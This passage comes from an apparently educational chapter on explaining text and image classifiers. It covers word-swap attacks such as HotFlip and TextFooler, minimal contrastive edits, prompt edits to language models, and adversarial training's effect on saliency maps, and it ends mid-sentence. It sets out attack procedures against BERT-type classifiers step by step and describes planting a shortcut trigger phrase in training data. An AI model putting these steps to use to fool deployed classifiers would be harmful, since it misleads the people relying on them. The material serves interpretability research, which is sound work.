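The methods described so far adjust the numbers that make up an input, for example by making a pixel 1% brighter. Words can't be changed this gradually, since no word is 1% of the way from "good" to "bad". A classifier represents each word as a list of numbers, called an embedding, but changing those numbers seldom produces the embedding of another real word, so people usually can't read the change as an edit to the text.

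Researchers who want readable changes have to search among real edits to the text, and they need a different definition of "close". An edit can count as close because it changes few words, keeps the meaning similar, or leaves the text fluent. Attackers need the meaning to stay the same, because otherwise the model would be right to change its answer, but explanations can also use edits that change the meaning. If changing "good" to "bad" flips a sentiment classifier's prediction, the classifier responds to the meaning of that word. It also responds to something other than meaning if a synonym flips the prediction.

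### HotFlip and TextFooler

Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, use gradients to choose the swap. They represent each position in the text by a list with one entry per word in the vocabulary, where the entry for the current word is 1 and all the others are 0. Replacing word a with word b at position i lowers a's entry by 1 and raises b's by 1. If J is the loss, the estimated rise in loss is

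∂J/∂x(i, b) − ∂J/∂x(i, a)

The search then works like this:

1. Run the network once forwards and once backwards to get the gradient for every entry.
2. Compute the difference above for every position and every allowed replacement.
3. Keep the few edited texts with the highest estimated loss.
4. Repeat from each of these, adding up the estimates along the way, until the prediction flips or the budget of swaps runs out.

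Testing every single-word swap directly on a 20-word review with a vocabulary of 20,000 words would take 400,000 runs of the model. Estimating the effects of swaps from the gradient takes far fewer runs but is less accurate, because a swap is often too large a change for the gradient to predict its effect reliably.

Ebrahimi and colleagues mainly attacked classifiers that read text letter by letter. Changing "mood" to "mooP" in a report on a South African township's anniversary changed the classifier's prediction from world news, with 57% confidence, to science and technology, with 95% confidence. When they swapped whole words, they required the original and replacement to have the same part of speech and embeddings with a cosine similarity above 0.8, and they did not replace common function words. Under these rules, they could flip the predictions for only 41 film reviews with one or two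 swaps, or 2% of those the classifier had labeled correctly.

Some of the 41 are informative. One dismissive review calls "Enigma" a good name for such an obtuse film, and changing "good" to "terrific" flips the prediction. The praise is for the title, so the edit suggests that the classifier gives "terrific" a lot of weight whatever the word describes.

TextFooler, an attack by Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, needs only the model's output scores:

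1. Delete each word in turn and record how far the score of the original class falls. If the deletion changes the predicted class, add the rise in the new class's score.
2. Rank the words by this number and drop function words.
3. Take the highest-ranked word and collect up to 50 synonyms with the same part of speech. Discard any that change the meaning of the whole sentence too much, according to a separate model that compares sentences.
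4. If some synonyms flip the prediction, use the one that preserves the meaning best, and stop.
5. Otherwise keep the synonym that lowers the original class's score most, provided that it lowers it at all, and go on to the next word.

The table gives results for BERT, a widely used language model that Jin and colleagues trained as a classifier. For the last column, they changed the same share of words but picked them at random.

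| Task | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Words changed | Accuracy after, random words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (single sentences) | 86.0% | 11.5% | 16.7% | 68.3% |
| News topics | 94.2% | 12.5% | 22.0% | 80.8% |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 89.4% | 4.0% | 18.5% | 59.2% |

The gap between the two "after" columns is decent evidence for the deletion ranking. Words whose removal moves the score are also the words where a synonym does most damage, so two different kinds of intervention point to the same places. (A faithfulness test called adversarial sensitivity also uses attacks of this sort.)

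People gave the edited film reviews the same label as the originals 92% of the time, so most of the flips are mistakes by the model. The flips also tend to be specific to one model. On longer film reviews, two older networks were still about 85% accurate on texts that had fooled BERT. As with images, a flip may therefore depend on a quirk of one classifier.

### One review, three edits

Suppose a classifier adds up a weight for each word and predicts "positive" if the total is above zero. The review "slow but moving" has weights of −1, 0 and 3, so it scores 2. The synonyms of "moving" are "touching" (2) and "emotional" (1.5), and those of "slow" are "unhurried" (0) and "sluggish" (−4). The most negative word in the vocabulary is "dull" (−5).

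| Search | Edited review | New score | Words changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotFlip, any word allowed | slow but dull | −6 | 1 |
| HotFlip, synonyms only | sluggish but moving | −1 | 1 |
| TextFooler | sluggish but emotional | −2.5 | 2 |

When HotFlip can make any swap, it replaces "moving", because that lowers the score by 8. This matches what the classifier relied on. When it can only use synonyms, the best swap is "slow" to "sluggish", which flips the prediction. But "slow" already counted against the positive prediction, so a reader who takes the changed word to be the reason for that prediction mistakes evidence against it for support.

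TextFooler starts with "moving", since deleting it most reduces the model's confidence in its original prediction. Neither synonym flips the prediction, so TextFooler substitutes "emotional" and then replaces "slow" with "sluggish", which flips it. The first change was unnecessary, but TextFooler doesn't check for this. Restoring the original words one at a time, as with the columns of the census records, would reveal it.

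### MiCE and the trained editor

Attacks that preserve meaning are awkward to use as explanations. In *Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MiCE)*, Ross, Marasović and Peters (2020) drop the requirement to preserve meaning and use a two-stage method to find fluent edits that change the model's answer to a chosen alternative.

The first stage trains T5, a language model that fills in blanks, to act as an editor. Each training text has 20% to 55% of its words blanked out, in the places where the classifier's gradients are largest, and T5 learns to restore them given the text's label. The editor thus learns what wording goes with each label.

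In the second, they blank out part of the text to be explained, give the editor the label they want, and have it write 15 versions. They use binary search to look for the smallest share of the text they can blank out and still flip the classifier's prediction. If no version flips it, they repeat the process from the three best versions, for up to three rounds.

| Task | Predictions flipped | Size of edit | Fluency |
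|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 100% | 17.3% of words | 0.98 |
| Newsgroup topics | 99.2% | 26.1% | 0.97 |
| Multiple-choice reading questions | 91.5% | 33.1% | 0.98 |

The fluency score compares how predictable the edited and original texts are to a language model, with 1 meaning equally predictable. The editor and this score both use T5, so the score may slightly overstate how fluent the edits are.

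The method's edits are less minimal than its name suggests. An edit of 17.3% changes about 40 words in a 230-word review. TextFooler changed only 6.1% of the words in reviews from the same collection, though against a different classifier. Ross and colleagues accept that part of an edit might have been enough to flip the prediction, and say that searching for a strictly minimal one would take too much computation. Each edit already takes about 15 seconds.

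They also compared MiCE's edits with those of people who had edited 76 of the reviews to reverse their sentiment. The edits were similar in size, but MiCE changed only 30% of the words that people had changed. This low overlap doesn't count against MiCE, because its edits were meant to change the classifier's prediction rather than the review's meaning. But it does mean that several very different edits to the same review can work.

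MiCE is most convincing as a source of hypotheses. In one enthusiastic review, it changed the closing rating from 7/10 to 4/10, and the prediction became negative even though the praise remained. Ross and colleagues then counted which words were removed or inserted in 902 small edits more often than their frequency would predict. Ratings were near the top. Edits toward "positive" removed low ratings and inserted high ones, and edits toward "negative" did the opposite. A pattern across hundreds of reviews is much better evidence of a shortcut than a single edit.

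They also planted a shortcut by putting the phrase "It is interesting to note that" before the sentence with the correct answer in 10% of the training examples for the reading questions. The resulting classifier was as accurate as the normal one, at 84%, so its test score did not reveal the shortcut. But 17.2% of MiCE's edits contained the phrase. A heat map could not have revealed the shortcut, since it can only mark words in the text and the phrase was usually absent.

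The result needs a control, because MiCE's editor normally trains on the classifier's own data. If this editor had seen the altered examples, it could have learned to write the phrase regardless of what the classifier uses, much as an image generator adds wrinkles along with grey hair. Running the same editor with a classifier that lacks the planted shortcut would show how often the phrase appears anyway.

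### Fragments that keep the prediction

Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, do the opposite of an attack by removing words without changing the prediction. They remove the least important word, recompute the importances, and repeat until the next removal would change the prediction. A word's importance is the drop in confidence when it is removed, which they estimate from the gradient. For the toy classifier above, this would remove "slow" and "but" and leave "moving", a sensible summary of why the review counted as positive.

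Real networks gave strange results. One system answered questions about a passage in which Nikola Tesla spends an investor's money on his experiments in Colorado Springs. When the question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" was cut to the single word "did", the system still gave the right answer, and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91. The sufficiency score from the removal tests is then 0.78 − 0.91 = −0.13, which is better than the score for a perfect explanation.

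Feng and colleagues showed people the full texts and the fragments. The models' answers were the same for both and correct in every sampled case.

| Task | Words left on average | People's accuracy, full text | People's accuracy, fragment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a passage | 2.3 | 80.6 | 31.7 |
| Questions about an image | 2.3 | 76.1 | 40.6 |
| Sentence pairs, "follows" | 1.5 | 76.4 | 27.7 |
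| Sentence pairs, "neutral" | 1.5 | 55.4 | 52.7 |
| Sentence pairs, "contradicts" | 1.5 | 76.2 | 60.6 |

When people had to choose between a fragment and the same number of randomly kept words, they split close to evenly on most tasks.

Feng and colleagues blame the models rather than the explanations. In the question "Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl?", the first word removed was "Broncos", and the model stayed confident in the right answer even though the passage describes two teams with different practice grounds. An explanation that gives "Broncos" no importance therefore correctly describes a model that ignores which team the question is about. Feng and colleagues attribute this to overconfidence, because ordinary training never teaches a model to be unsure about a text that has no sensible answer.

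That argument is strong for "Broncos", because the deletion is a single step from a natural question and anyone can repeat it. It is weaker for the final fragments, because a one-word question is far off-distribution. The model may have used "Tesla", "spend" and "money" to answer the full question, then defaulted to the most conspicuous phrase in the passage when given only "did". The fragment proves that the model can give the same answer without the other words, but not that it used "did" to answer the full question.

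However, when Feng and colleagues gave 150 of the sentence-pair fragments to a network with a different design, it made the same prediction as the original network for 81.3% of them. Both networks probably learned the same regularities from the data. Earlier research had found that models can do this task without seeing the first sentence of the pair, because the wording of the second often reveals the label.

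Feng and colleagues then trained the models further, rewarding them for correct answers on normal texts and for uncertainty on the fragments:

Σ log f(correct label | full text) + λ Σ H(f( · | fragment))

H is the entropy of the model's output, which is highest when all answers are equally likely. Accuracy on normal texts barely changed. The Tesla question now shrank only to "spend Astor money on ?", and people's accuracy on the passage fragments rose from 31.7% to 51.6%.

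The same method gives more sensible results on a retrained model, which supports attributing the earlier results to the model rather than the method. But the retraining penalised confidence on exactly the kind of fragment the method produces, so longer fragments are unsurprising. They don't show whether the model now processes full questions differently.

Heat maps of word importance can also be fragile. In a question about a free advertisement, removing one unimportant word turned "advertisement" from the most important word into the least important without changing the answer, so the ranking applied only to the question's exact wording.

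### Editing the prompt of a language model

A large language model that writes free text has no fixed set of classes, so someone has to define a flip. Luss, Miehling and Dhurandhar (2024), in *CELL your Model*, let the user supply a function g that scores how the new reply compares with the old one. For a prompt x₀, they look for the edited prompt x that solves

minimise edits(x₀, x) subject to g(x₀, reply to x₀, reply to x) ≥ threshold

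They tried three versions of g:

- **Preference** is how much less helpful the new reply is, as judged by a model trained on people's preferences.
- **Contradiction** is the probability, from a classifier of sentence pairs, that the new reply contradicts the old one. They subtract the probability it gives for the old reply contradicting itself, which ought to be near zero.
- For summaries, the score is high when the prompts share most of their wording and the replies do not.

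The search splits the prompt into short pieces, replaces some of them with text from a fill-in model, sends each new prompt to the language model and scores the reply. A simple version tries every piece, keeps the best replacement and repeats with the remaining pieces. CELL itself sets a fixed limit on the number of calls, which matters for long documents, and divides them between new edits and further edits to promising prompts.

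In one example, a Llama model answered a question about right-wing conservatism by saying that political trends are complex. It gave the opposite answer when "right-wing" was removed from the question. In another example, the model gave an informative reply about its job only when asked for the most important part instead of the worst.

On 500 prompts about moral questions, CELL found a less preferred reply for 88% to 95% of prompts, but a contradictory one for only 58% to 79%, depending on the model and the size of the pieces. The same prompt can therefore have an explanation under one definition of a flip and none under another. Similarly, the choice of distance measure determined which feature was identified as responsible.

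Luss and colleagues also asked a language model to edit the prompt so that the reply would contradict the original. This worked for 12% to 15% of prompts, compared with 75% to 85% for CELL. The comparison favours CELL because it could test many prompts against a contradiction score, while the language model had one try.

A language model can give different replies to the same prompt, so a search through many prompts will sometimes find a contradictory reply that the original prompt could also have produced. CELL's success rate rose from 75% to about 84% as Luss and colleagues made the model's output more random, which is consistent with some successes being due to chance but does not prove it. A user can check for this by running both prompts several times and comparing how often each kind of reply appears.

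### Asking the model for its own counterfactual

Asking a language model what would have changed its answer would take far less work than searching for an edit that changes it. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, tested this in a setting where they could work out the right answer. They described people and houses by two to four features and asked models to predict whether someone earns over $50,000, whether a house costs over $1.5 million, or whether a patient has heart disease. Each dataset had 1,600 to 1,936 entries, covering every combination of the allowed values. They mapped a model's whole decision boundary by collecting its prediction for every entry.

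They then asked the model to revise each entry so that it would have predicted the other class, and put the revised entry to the model in a fresh conversation. Validity is the share of revisions that flip the prediction. For valid ones,

excess distance = distance to the revision − distance to the nearest entry that flips

The distance averages the changes in the features, each as a fraction of its range, so 1 is the full span of the dataset.

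Seven models took part: Gemma 2 27B, Llama 3.3 70B, two versions of DeepSeek-R1, Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4.1 and o3. Asked simply for a counterfactual, they nearly always flipped their predictions, but by overshooting. When o3 had to push a house over $1.5 million, it returned the largest house in the dataset 46% of the time. Asked for the smallest change, the models were too timid. Average validity on the income data fell from 97% to 36%. These are the figures for o3:

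| | Income | House prices | Heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excess distance, any counterfactual | 0.16 | 0.42 | 0.50 |
| Excess distance, smallest change | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Found the exact minimum, any counterfactual | 4.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Found the exact minimum, smallest change | 26.2% | 23.9% | 17.5% |

The low excess distances in the second row were calculated only from valid revisions, and the share of o3's revisions that were valid had dropped to around 40%. No model found the exact minimum more than 32% of the time on any dataset.

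A false explanation is a more serious failure than an uninformative one. "A mansion would have cost more than $1.5 million" is true of the model but tells the user almost nothing. "One more bathroom would have changed my answer" is a false statement about the model if the extra bathroom wouldn't have changed its answer. Faithfulness is usually hard to check, but a single query to the model is enough to check a claim like this.

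Mayne and colleagues ruled out several alternative explanations. The pattern held for Llama under three other distance measures and twenty rewordings of each request. When they reworded the income question 50 times, Llama's decision boundary moved only slightly, and 91.4% of its failed revisions failed under every wording. Arithmetic was not the obstacle for the best models either, since o3 correctly picked the nearest of four candidates in all 1,000 trials.

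The more likely cause is that the models don't predict their own behaviour. In 30 reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1 70B, the model compared distances correctly but treated the classifier as an outside system that it could not consult. Explicitly telling the model to predict its own answers raised validity only from 21.4% to 23.3%. Mayne and colleagues point out that training never rewards a model for knowing what it would say in another conversation.

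Those models are from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may do better. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) asked ten Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models, ranging from 1 billion to over 70 billion parameters, to edit film reviews and sentence pairs so that their own predictions would change. The share of edits that worked rose by 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size. Both model families date from 2024, so the study doesn't show how well current frontier models do.

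Mayne and colleagues saw no clear link between a model's general ability and its performance, but the two findings are compatible. Kalyvas and colleagues could measure how similar the edited text was to the original but not how far it overshot the boundary, because nobody can list every possible edit to free text. A model can also easily flip the prediction for a film review without self-knowledge, since changing "wonderful" to "dreadful" would flip almost any sentiment classifier's prediction. A larger model is better at writing such edits. Testing each edit on other models would help, because an edit that flips all their predictions reveals little about the model that wrote it.

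Kalyvas and colleagues also asked the model to name the key words behind its prediction before editing them. The edits became smaller and overlapped more with the words that people had marked as evidence, which made the explanations more plausible. However, the explanations were also less faithful, because fewer of the edits flipped the prediction.

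## How adversarial training changes explanations

On an ordinary image classifier, the smallest change that flips a prediction usually looks like static, and so does the gradient. Tsipras and colleagues noticed in 2019 that gradients are far easier to read in networks trained to withstand attacks. For example, a heat map of the gradient for a photograph of a dog shows the dog's outline. This may be because the explanation describes its network more faithfully, or because the network itself has become easier to describe, which would not be a gain in faithfulness.

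### Training on attacked inputs

Ordinary training adjusts a network's weights to reduce the loss on the training examples. Adversarial training reduces the loss on the worst nearby version of each example:

minimise over the weights: average of [maximum over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of loss(f(x + δ), y)]

Here y is the correct label and ε is the radius of the attack. The program attacks each batch of examples with PGD, then updates the weights using the attacked inputs and their original labels. Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, ran eight PGD steps for every update, which makes training several times slower. Their robust networks were also less accurate on unaltered images. Another method takes less computation because it skips the attack and instead adds a penalty on the size of the gradient to the ordinary loss.

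A small example shows why adversarial training removes faint patterns from the gradient. Suppose a visible feature u is +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and a faint pattern v is +0.05 for cats and −0.05 for dogs. An ordinary network learns the score u + 40v, which is 3 for a cat. An L-infinity attack of radius 0.1 can lower u to 0.9 and v to −0.05, so the score falls to −1.1 and the prediction flips. Because the attack can always reverse the sign of v, adversarial training drives the weight on v to zero and leaves the score u. The gradient with respect to (u, v) changes from (1, 40) to (1, 0).

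Both gradients describe their networks perfectly, because both networks are linear. The first network did rely mostly on the faint pattern, as its gradient showed. The new gradient is easier to understand only because adversarial training changed the network.

Adversarial training can make explanations more faithful when the network is not linear. The small loan network from earlier had a gradient of (1, 0) at the applicant, which did not reflect the penalty for short tenure a little further away. If training makes the gradient change more slowly, it stays accurate over a greater distance.

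### Gradients that look like the image

Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, tried to measure the effect. They define alignment as

alignment = |x · g| / ‖g‖

where g is the gradient of the predicted class's score. For a given image, alignment is highest when the gradient is a multiple of the image itself.

In a linear classifier with two classes and no constant term, alignment equals the distance to the decision boundary. The applicant who scores 10 under 4a + 3b has an alignment of 10/5 = 2, and the smallest L2 change that takes her to the boundary is also 2. With a constant term, the two values can differ. Under the original model, 4a + 3b − 7, her alignment is still 2 but the boundary is 0.6 away.

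ReLU networks have many such constants. Etmann and colleagues prove that the distance to the boundary, estimated from the gradients at the input, is at most the alignment plus a remainder that comes from these constants. (Alignment here uses the difference between the predicted class's score and its nearest rival's.) If robustness grows while the remainder stays small, alignment has to grow too.

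They tested this on 16 networks for handwritten digits and on a ResNet50 for ImageNet, retrained with seven strengths of the gradient penalty. On ImageNet, the median alignment rose with the median robustness. On the digits, it rose and then levelled off. But within a single ImageNet network, the robustness of the prediction for an image had no visible correlation with how well its gradient aligned with that image.

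The ImageNet result is weaker than it appears, because alignment ignores the sign of x · g. Etmann and colleagues report that the median signed value was about zero, so the gradient pointed away from the image about as often as towards it. The rise in median alignment shows that the signed values spread out, not that gradients came to match their images.

Alignment is also a poor measure of faithfulness, because a method that returned a copy of the image as its explanation would get the highest alignment for every network. Etmann and colleagues warn against equating alignment with interpretability, because alignment depends on how the image is encoded and leaves out anything the gradient marks where pixel values are zero, such as the black background of a digit.

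### Gradients that match the boundary

Wang and colleagues asked whether the gradient at the input agrees with the gradient at the nearest boundary point (BSM), a question closer to faithfulness. Their Proposition 1 implies that the two should agree if the gradient changes slowly. They measured the L2 distance between the two gradients for ResNet50 networks on ImageNet, and also between integrated gradients and their boundary version, BIG.

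| Distance between | Standard training | L2 attacks, radius 3 | L-infinity attacks, radius 4/255 | L-infinity attacks, radius 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient and BSM | 8.48 | 0.41 | 2.25 | 1.61 |
| Integrated gradients and BIG | 17.07 | 0.69 | 1.74 | 1.45 |

The distance between the gradients falls from 8.48 to 0.41, which is a large drop, especially since the boundary of a robust network is usually further away. However, this distance depends on the gradients' lengths as well as their directions, and adversarial training tends to shorten gradients. Two perpendicular gradients of length 0.29 would also be 0.41 apart, but they would rank the features quite differently. Reporting the angle between the gradients would have shown whether their directions became more similar.

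Wang and colleagues conclude that on robust networks, ordinary integrated gradients give "effectively identical explanations" to the boundary methods, which take more computation. Their figures don't quite support this. On the network trained with L2 attacks, the boundary method BIG placed 74% of its positive attribution inside the box around the object, compared with 65% for integrated gradients. The plain gradient placed 60% there, up from 47% on the standard network.

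### Retraining on masked images

Shah and colleagues tested whether the pixels with the largest gradients contain the information that identifies the class. Their test, DiffROAR, avoids the off-distribution problem of ordinary removal tests by training new networks on the masked images:

1. Train a network and rank the pixels of every image by the size of their gradients.
2. Make one copy of the dataset that keeps only the top k% of pixels in each image, and another that keeps only the bottom k%. Set all other pixels to zero.
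3. Train a new network of the same design on each copy, and measure its accuracy on test images masked in the same way.
4. Subtract the accuracy for the bottom pixels from the accuracy for the top pixels.

A random ranking scores zero on average. Standard ResNets scored below zero on CIFAR-10 and on a ten-class version of ImageNet when k was under 40%, so the pixels with the largest gradients were less useful for recognising the class than those with the smallest. Adversarially trained ResNets scored above zero at every k below 100%, and their scores rose with the attack radius used in training. Three other network designs gave similar results. With 20% of the pixels kept, these three designs scored about −5, 1 and 2 percentage points after standard training, and about 15 after adversarial training.

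These results are good evidence that robust networks' gradients point to informative pixels, but weaker evidence about faithfulness, because DiffROAR measures what a new network can learn from the pixels, not what the original network used. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that the test assumes the two networks learn the same features. This is doubtful for standard networks, because the relabelling experiment showed that they use faint patterns, and setting the surrounding pixels to zero could easily destroy these. A standard network's gradient might then correctly mark a pattern that the new network can no longer find.

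### Planted blocks with no information

To get around this, Shah and colleagues built BlockMNIST, a dataset in which they knew where the evidence was. Each image consists of two blocks, one above the other. One block contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class, and the other contains a square pattern that gives no information about the class because it is the same in every image. The digit is at the top in half the images and at the bottom in the rest.

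Standard and robust networks both reached 99.99% accuracy. Blanking out the uninformative block changed almost no predictions, so the evidence must have come from the digit. Yet the standard networks' gradients highlighted both blocks, while the robust networks' gradients highlighted only the digit. Five other attribution methods, including integrated gradients and the smoothed gradient, also highlighted the uninformative block on standard networks but not on robust ones.

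Shah and colleagues call this feature leakage. They think an image's gradient highlights places where the digit appears in other images as well as where it appears in this one. When they put the digit at the top of every image, the standard networks' gradients stopped highlighting the bottom block, as expected if they are right.

They also proved a version of the result for very wide networks with one hidden layer, using simplified data in which each image has ten slots. One of the first five slots holds the class signal, +1 or −1, and all the others hold 0. They showed that at least one classifier with the largest possible margin, the kind that training should approach, has a gradient that is equally large in all five slots that could hold the signal and zero in the rest. Networks with 10,000 hidden neurons behaved this way after standard training. After training against L-infinity attacks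 of radius 0.35, their gradients highlighted the slot that held the signal.

A simple example may show why. Suppose the standard network adds up the first five slots, and the first slot holds +1 while the others hold 0. An attack can lower every slot by 0.35, which takes the total from 1 to −0.75 and flips the prediction. A network can withstand this attack by ignoring values between −0.35 and 0.35 and counting only the excess beyond that range. After the attack, the first slot holds 0.65 and contributes 0.30, and the other slots contribute nothing. On the original image, this network's gradient is 1 in the first slot and 0 in the others.

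That is the right answer to the question of where in this image the evidence was, so in BlockMNIST, adversarial training made the gradient a more faithful answer to that question.

It is the wrong answer for someone who wants to know what could change the prediction. If the second slot held −1 instead of 0, it would contribute −0.65 and exactly cancel the signal in the first slot. The robust network's output still depends on the second slot being empty, but its gradient there is zero, whereas the standard network's gradient shows this dependence. Shah and colleagues accept that the leaked gradients reflect real counterfactual changes to the uninformative block, but they object that a user who sees the block highlighted will think its present contents mattered.

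### Sensitivity in directions that real images never take

In *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023) offer a more general account of why robust networks have readable gradients. Real images fill only a thin, curved surface, called the data manifold, in the space of possible pixel values. A small change to an image can be split into a part that runs along this surface, such as a slight turn of the head, and a part that leaves it, such as static. Srinivas and colleagues call a network off-manifold robust if its output responds much less to changes that leave the surface than to changes in general.

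They prove that for very small random noise, this is equivalent to having a gradient that lies along the surface. Noise u changes the output by about g · u, where g is the gradient, so the average squared change is proportional to ‖g‖². If we count only the part of the noise that leaves the surface, the average is proportional to the squared length of the off-surface part of g. The off-surface fraction of the network's sensitivity therefore equals the off-surface fraction of ‖g‖².

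This theorem implies that a standard network's gradient looks noisy because the network is sensitive to noise in its input. That makes it harder to dismiss the gradient as a bad explanation.

Robust training penalises sensitivity in every direction, but Srinivas and colleagues argue that it reduces sensitivity more for changes that leave the surface than for changes along it. A network can stop responding to changes that leave the surface without raising its loss, because no training images lie off the surface. If it stops responding to changes along the surface, it can no longer tell the classes apart, and its loss rises. The researchers present this as a hypothesis supported by experiments, without a rigorous proof.

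In the experiments, they trained ResNet18 networks on CIFAR-10 with several robust training methods at increasing strengths. They estimated the surface with an autoencoder. To measure how natural a gradient looked, they compared it with the direction in which a diffusion model would alter the image to make it more typical. Three stages appeared:

- With little robust training, networks were accurate but more sensitive to changes off the surface than along it, and their gradients looked like noise.
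- With a moderate amount, sensitivity off the surface fell while sensitivity along it stayed about the same. Gradients looked most natural at this stage.
- With too much, networks also stopped responding to changes along the surface. Accuracy dropped steeply, and the gradients became less natural again.

More robustness is therefore not always better, even for producing attractive explanations. An explanation's natural look bears only on its plausibility, because the diffusion model contains no information about the classifier.

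Srinivas and colleagues tested more directly what the network uses. They added the letter "A", which was unrelated to the class, to images of handwritten digits, then added noise to either the digit or the letter. The standard network was already less sensitive to noise on the letter than on the digit, and this difference was much larger in the robust network. Here too, the robust network's cleaner gradient reflected its weaker response to irrelevant parts of the image.

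Adversarial perturbations change in the same way. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020), an overview of robustness research, describes how attacks on robust networks tend to produce recognisable features of the target class, to the point that people may see the result as a member of that class. The smallest change that flips such a network's prediction can be readable without a generator or a trained editor.

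### Text models and scores that can't be compared

Much of the evidence for readable gradients comes from images and may not apply to other kinds of data. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025) notes that in non-image data, the features that remain after adversarial training need not match patterns people perceive, and that such training can make explanations less faithful.

One encouraging result comes from medical coding, where a network assigns diagnosis codes to a patient's records and must identify the words that justify each code. Edin and colleagues (2024) penalised the size of the input gradient during training, so the network did not have to learn from evidence marked by people. According to *The Anatomy of Evidence* (2025), this was about as successful as training on marked evidence, although training on marked evidence produced more exact matches. The approach still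 needed some marked evidence to set the score above which a word counted as evidence. Success here means agreement with the people who marked the records, so the result shows that the explanations became more plausible.

In *Robust Infidelity*, Crothers, Viktor and Japkowicz (2023) concluded that scores from removal tests can't support claims that adversarial training makes text explanations more faithful, or that one language model is harder to interpret than another. They repeated, on a larger scale, a comparison by Yoo and Qi (2021), who had found that adversarial training raised these scores. Yoo and Qi had also found lower scores for RoBERTa than for BERT, and suggested that RoBERTa might be harder to interpret.

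Their measure, fidelity, masks words in order of importance until the prediction changes:

fidelity = 1 − average share of words masked before the prediction changes

They ranked the words with integrated gradients. Then they trained 32 networks on a mix of unaltered texts and texts altered by one of four attacks, including HotFlip and TextFooler. The table shows fidelity on unaltered texts, in percent, with the range across the four attacks.

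| Dataset | BERT before | BERT after | RoBERTa before | RoBERTa after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 49.1 | 45.4 to 49.9 | 45.5 | 42.0 to 49.2 |
| Tweets about climate change | 67.8 | 65.8 to 69.4 | 72.2 | 68.8 to 72.4 |
| Toxic comments, Wikipedia | 30.4 | 41.2 to 64.3 | 11.8 | 28.0 to 61.3 |
| Toxic comments, Civil Comments | 10.3 | 32.1 to 80.5 | 5.0 | 60.3 to 86.9 |

Crothers and colleagues see no consistent effect of adversarial training on fidelity, but their results differ by dataset. Fidelity hardly changed on the first two datasets and rose for all 16 networks on the toxic comments.

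The rise probably doesn't mean that the explanations improved. About 91% of the Wikipedia comments are harmless, and masking words in a polite comment, however many, won't make it toxic. The original RoBERTa network kept its prediction on 86% of the comments no matter how many words were masked, and each of these cases got the worst possible score regardless of the explanation. BERT kept its prediction on only 9%, although it was about as good at the task. To score well, a network has to start labelling harmless comments as toxic once enough words are masked. Perhaps the new networks did so because they had learned from altered texts to treat garbled writing as a sign of toxicity, but Crothers and colleagues did not test this.

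A removal score thus depends on how a network reacts to masked text as well as on the quality of the explanation. A robust network can even score worse, because masking a few key words to change a prediction is itself a kind of attack. Crothers and colleagues recommend using such scores only to compare explanations of the same network. To compare networks, one could at least subtract each network's score for a random ranking of the words. DiffROAR has a similar safeguard, since it compares the highest- and lowest-ranked pixels and trains new networks on the masked images.

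The scores can be informative within a single network. Before adversarial training, BERT's fidelity on film reviews was 49.1 for ordinary texts but 87.9 for texts that TextFooler had successfully altered. The attributions ranked the substituted words near the top, so masking a few of them changed the prediction. This supports integrated gradients, because the substitutions are known to have caused the wrong prediction.

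### Explaining the network that made the decision

Adversarial training produces a new network, whose explanations apply only to its own predictions. Suppose a hospital uses a standard classifier and a doctor finds its heat maps unreadable. Training a robust version and showing the doctor that version's heat maps instead would be misleading, since the standard classifier may have relied on faint patterns that the robust one ignores. The two may also disagree on the diagnosis. Wang and colleagues had to replace one of the photographs they had used to illustrate the standard network's explanations, because the robust network misclassified it.

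Smoothed gradients involve a milder version of this mistake, as do counterfactual images steered partly by a second, robust classifier. Both describe, at least in part, a network that nobody deployed.

The honest way to benefit from adversarial training is to deploy the robust network itself and accept the loss of accuracy. Even then, its explanations are not always better. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) reports that adversarial training usually makes heat maps sparser and more stable when the input changes, but that they can still change noticeably under perturbations that leave the prediction the same. Adding a small block that smooths the network's feature maps made the explanations more stable and was associated with higher ratings from people. The block is part of the network, so a hospital would have to install it before using the classifier for diagnoses, not when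 someone later asked for an explanation.

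## What tests of faithfulness show

An explanation built with an attack usually scores well on a test that uses the same attack, as Greedy-AS does on Robustness-R. Kiourti and colleagues call this kind of comparison biased.

Removal tests have the same problem. In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) searched directly for the words that give the best sufficiency and comprehensiveness scores on six text datasets. They included a random search, which tries sets of words at random and keeps the best, and controlled for each method's computing budget. LIME, integrated gradients and a search modelled on an adversarial attack did not consistently beat random search. Only a more refined search that Hase and colleagues designed did, and it led the next best method by up to 17 points on comprehensiveness.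 Anyone who defines faithfulness as a high score on these tests should use that search, but then the score can't also be evidence that the definition is right.

Better evidence comes from a check that the explanation method did not optimise. Experimenters can use a different kind of test, like the insertion and deletion tests of Greedy-AS, which gave conflicting results. They can also plant the evidence in a known place, which gives them a ground truth to compare the explanation against. Or they can retrain a network on only the features selected by the explanation method, as Shah and colleagues did.

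### Comparing explanations before and after an attack

Manna and Sett (2024), in *Faithfulness and the Notion of Adversarial Sensitivity in NLP Explanations*, use attacks to test explanation methods that were not built with attacks. They argue that if a small edit flips a prediction, the model must have reasoned differently about the two texts, so faithful explanations of the two texts should differ. They call the size of this difference adversarial sensitivity and measure it as follows:

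1. Edit a text until the prediction flips. Keep the edited text only if the model gives its new class a probability of at least 70%.
2. Explain the original and the edited text with the same method, and rank the words in each by importance.
3. Compute the distance between the two rankings, and average it over all successful attacks.

The distance is

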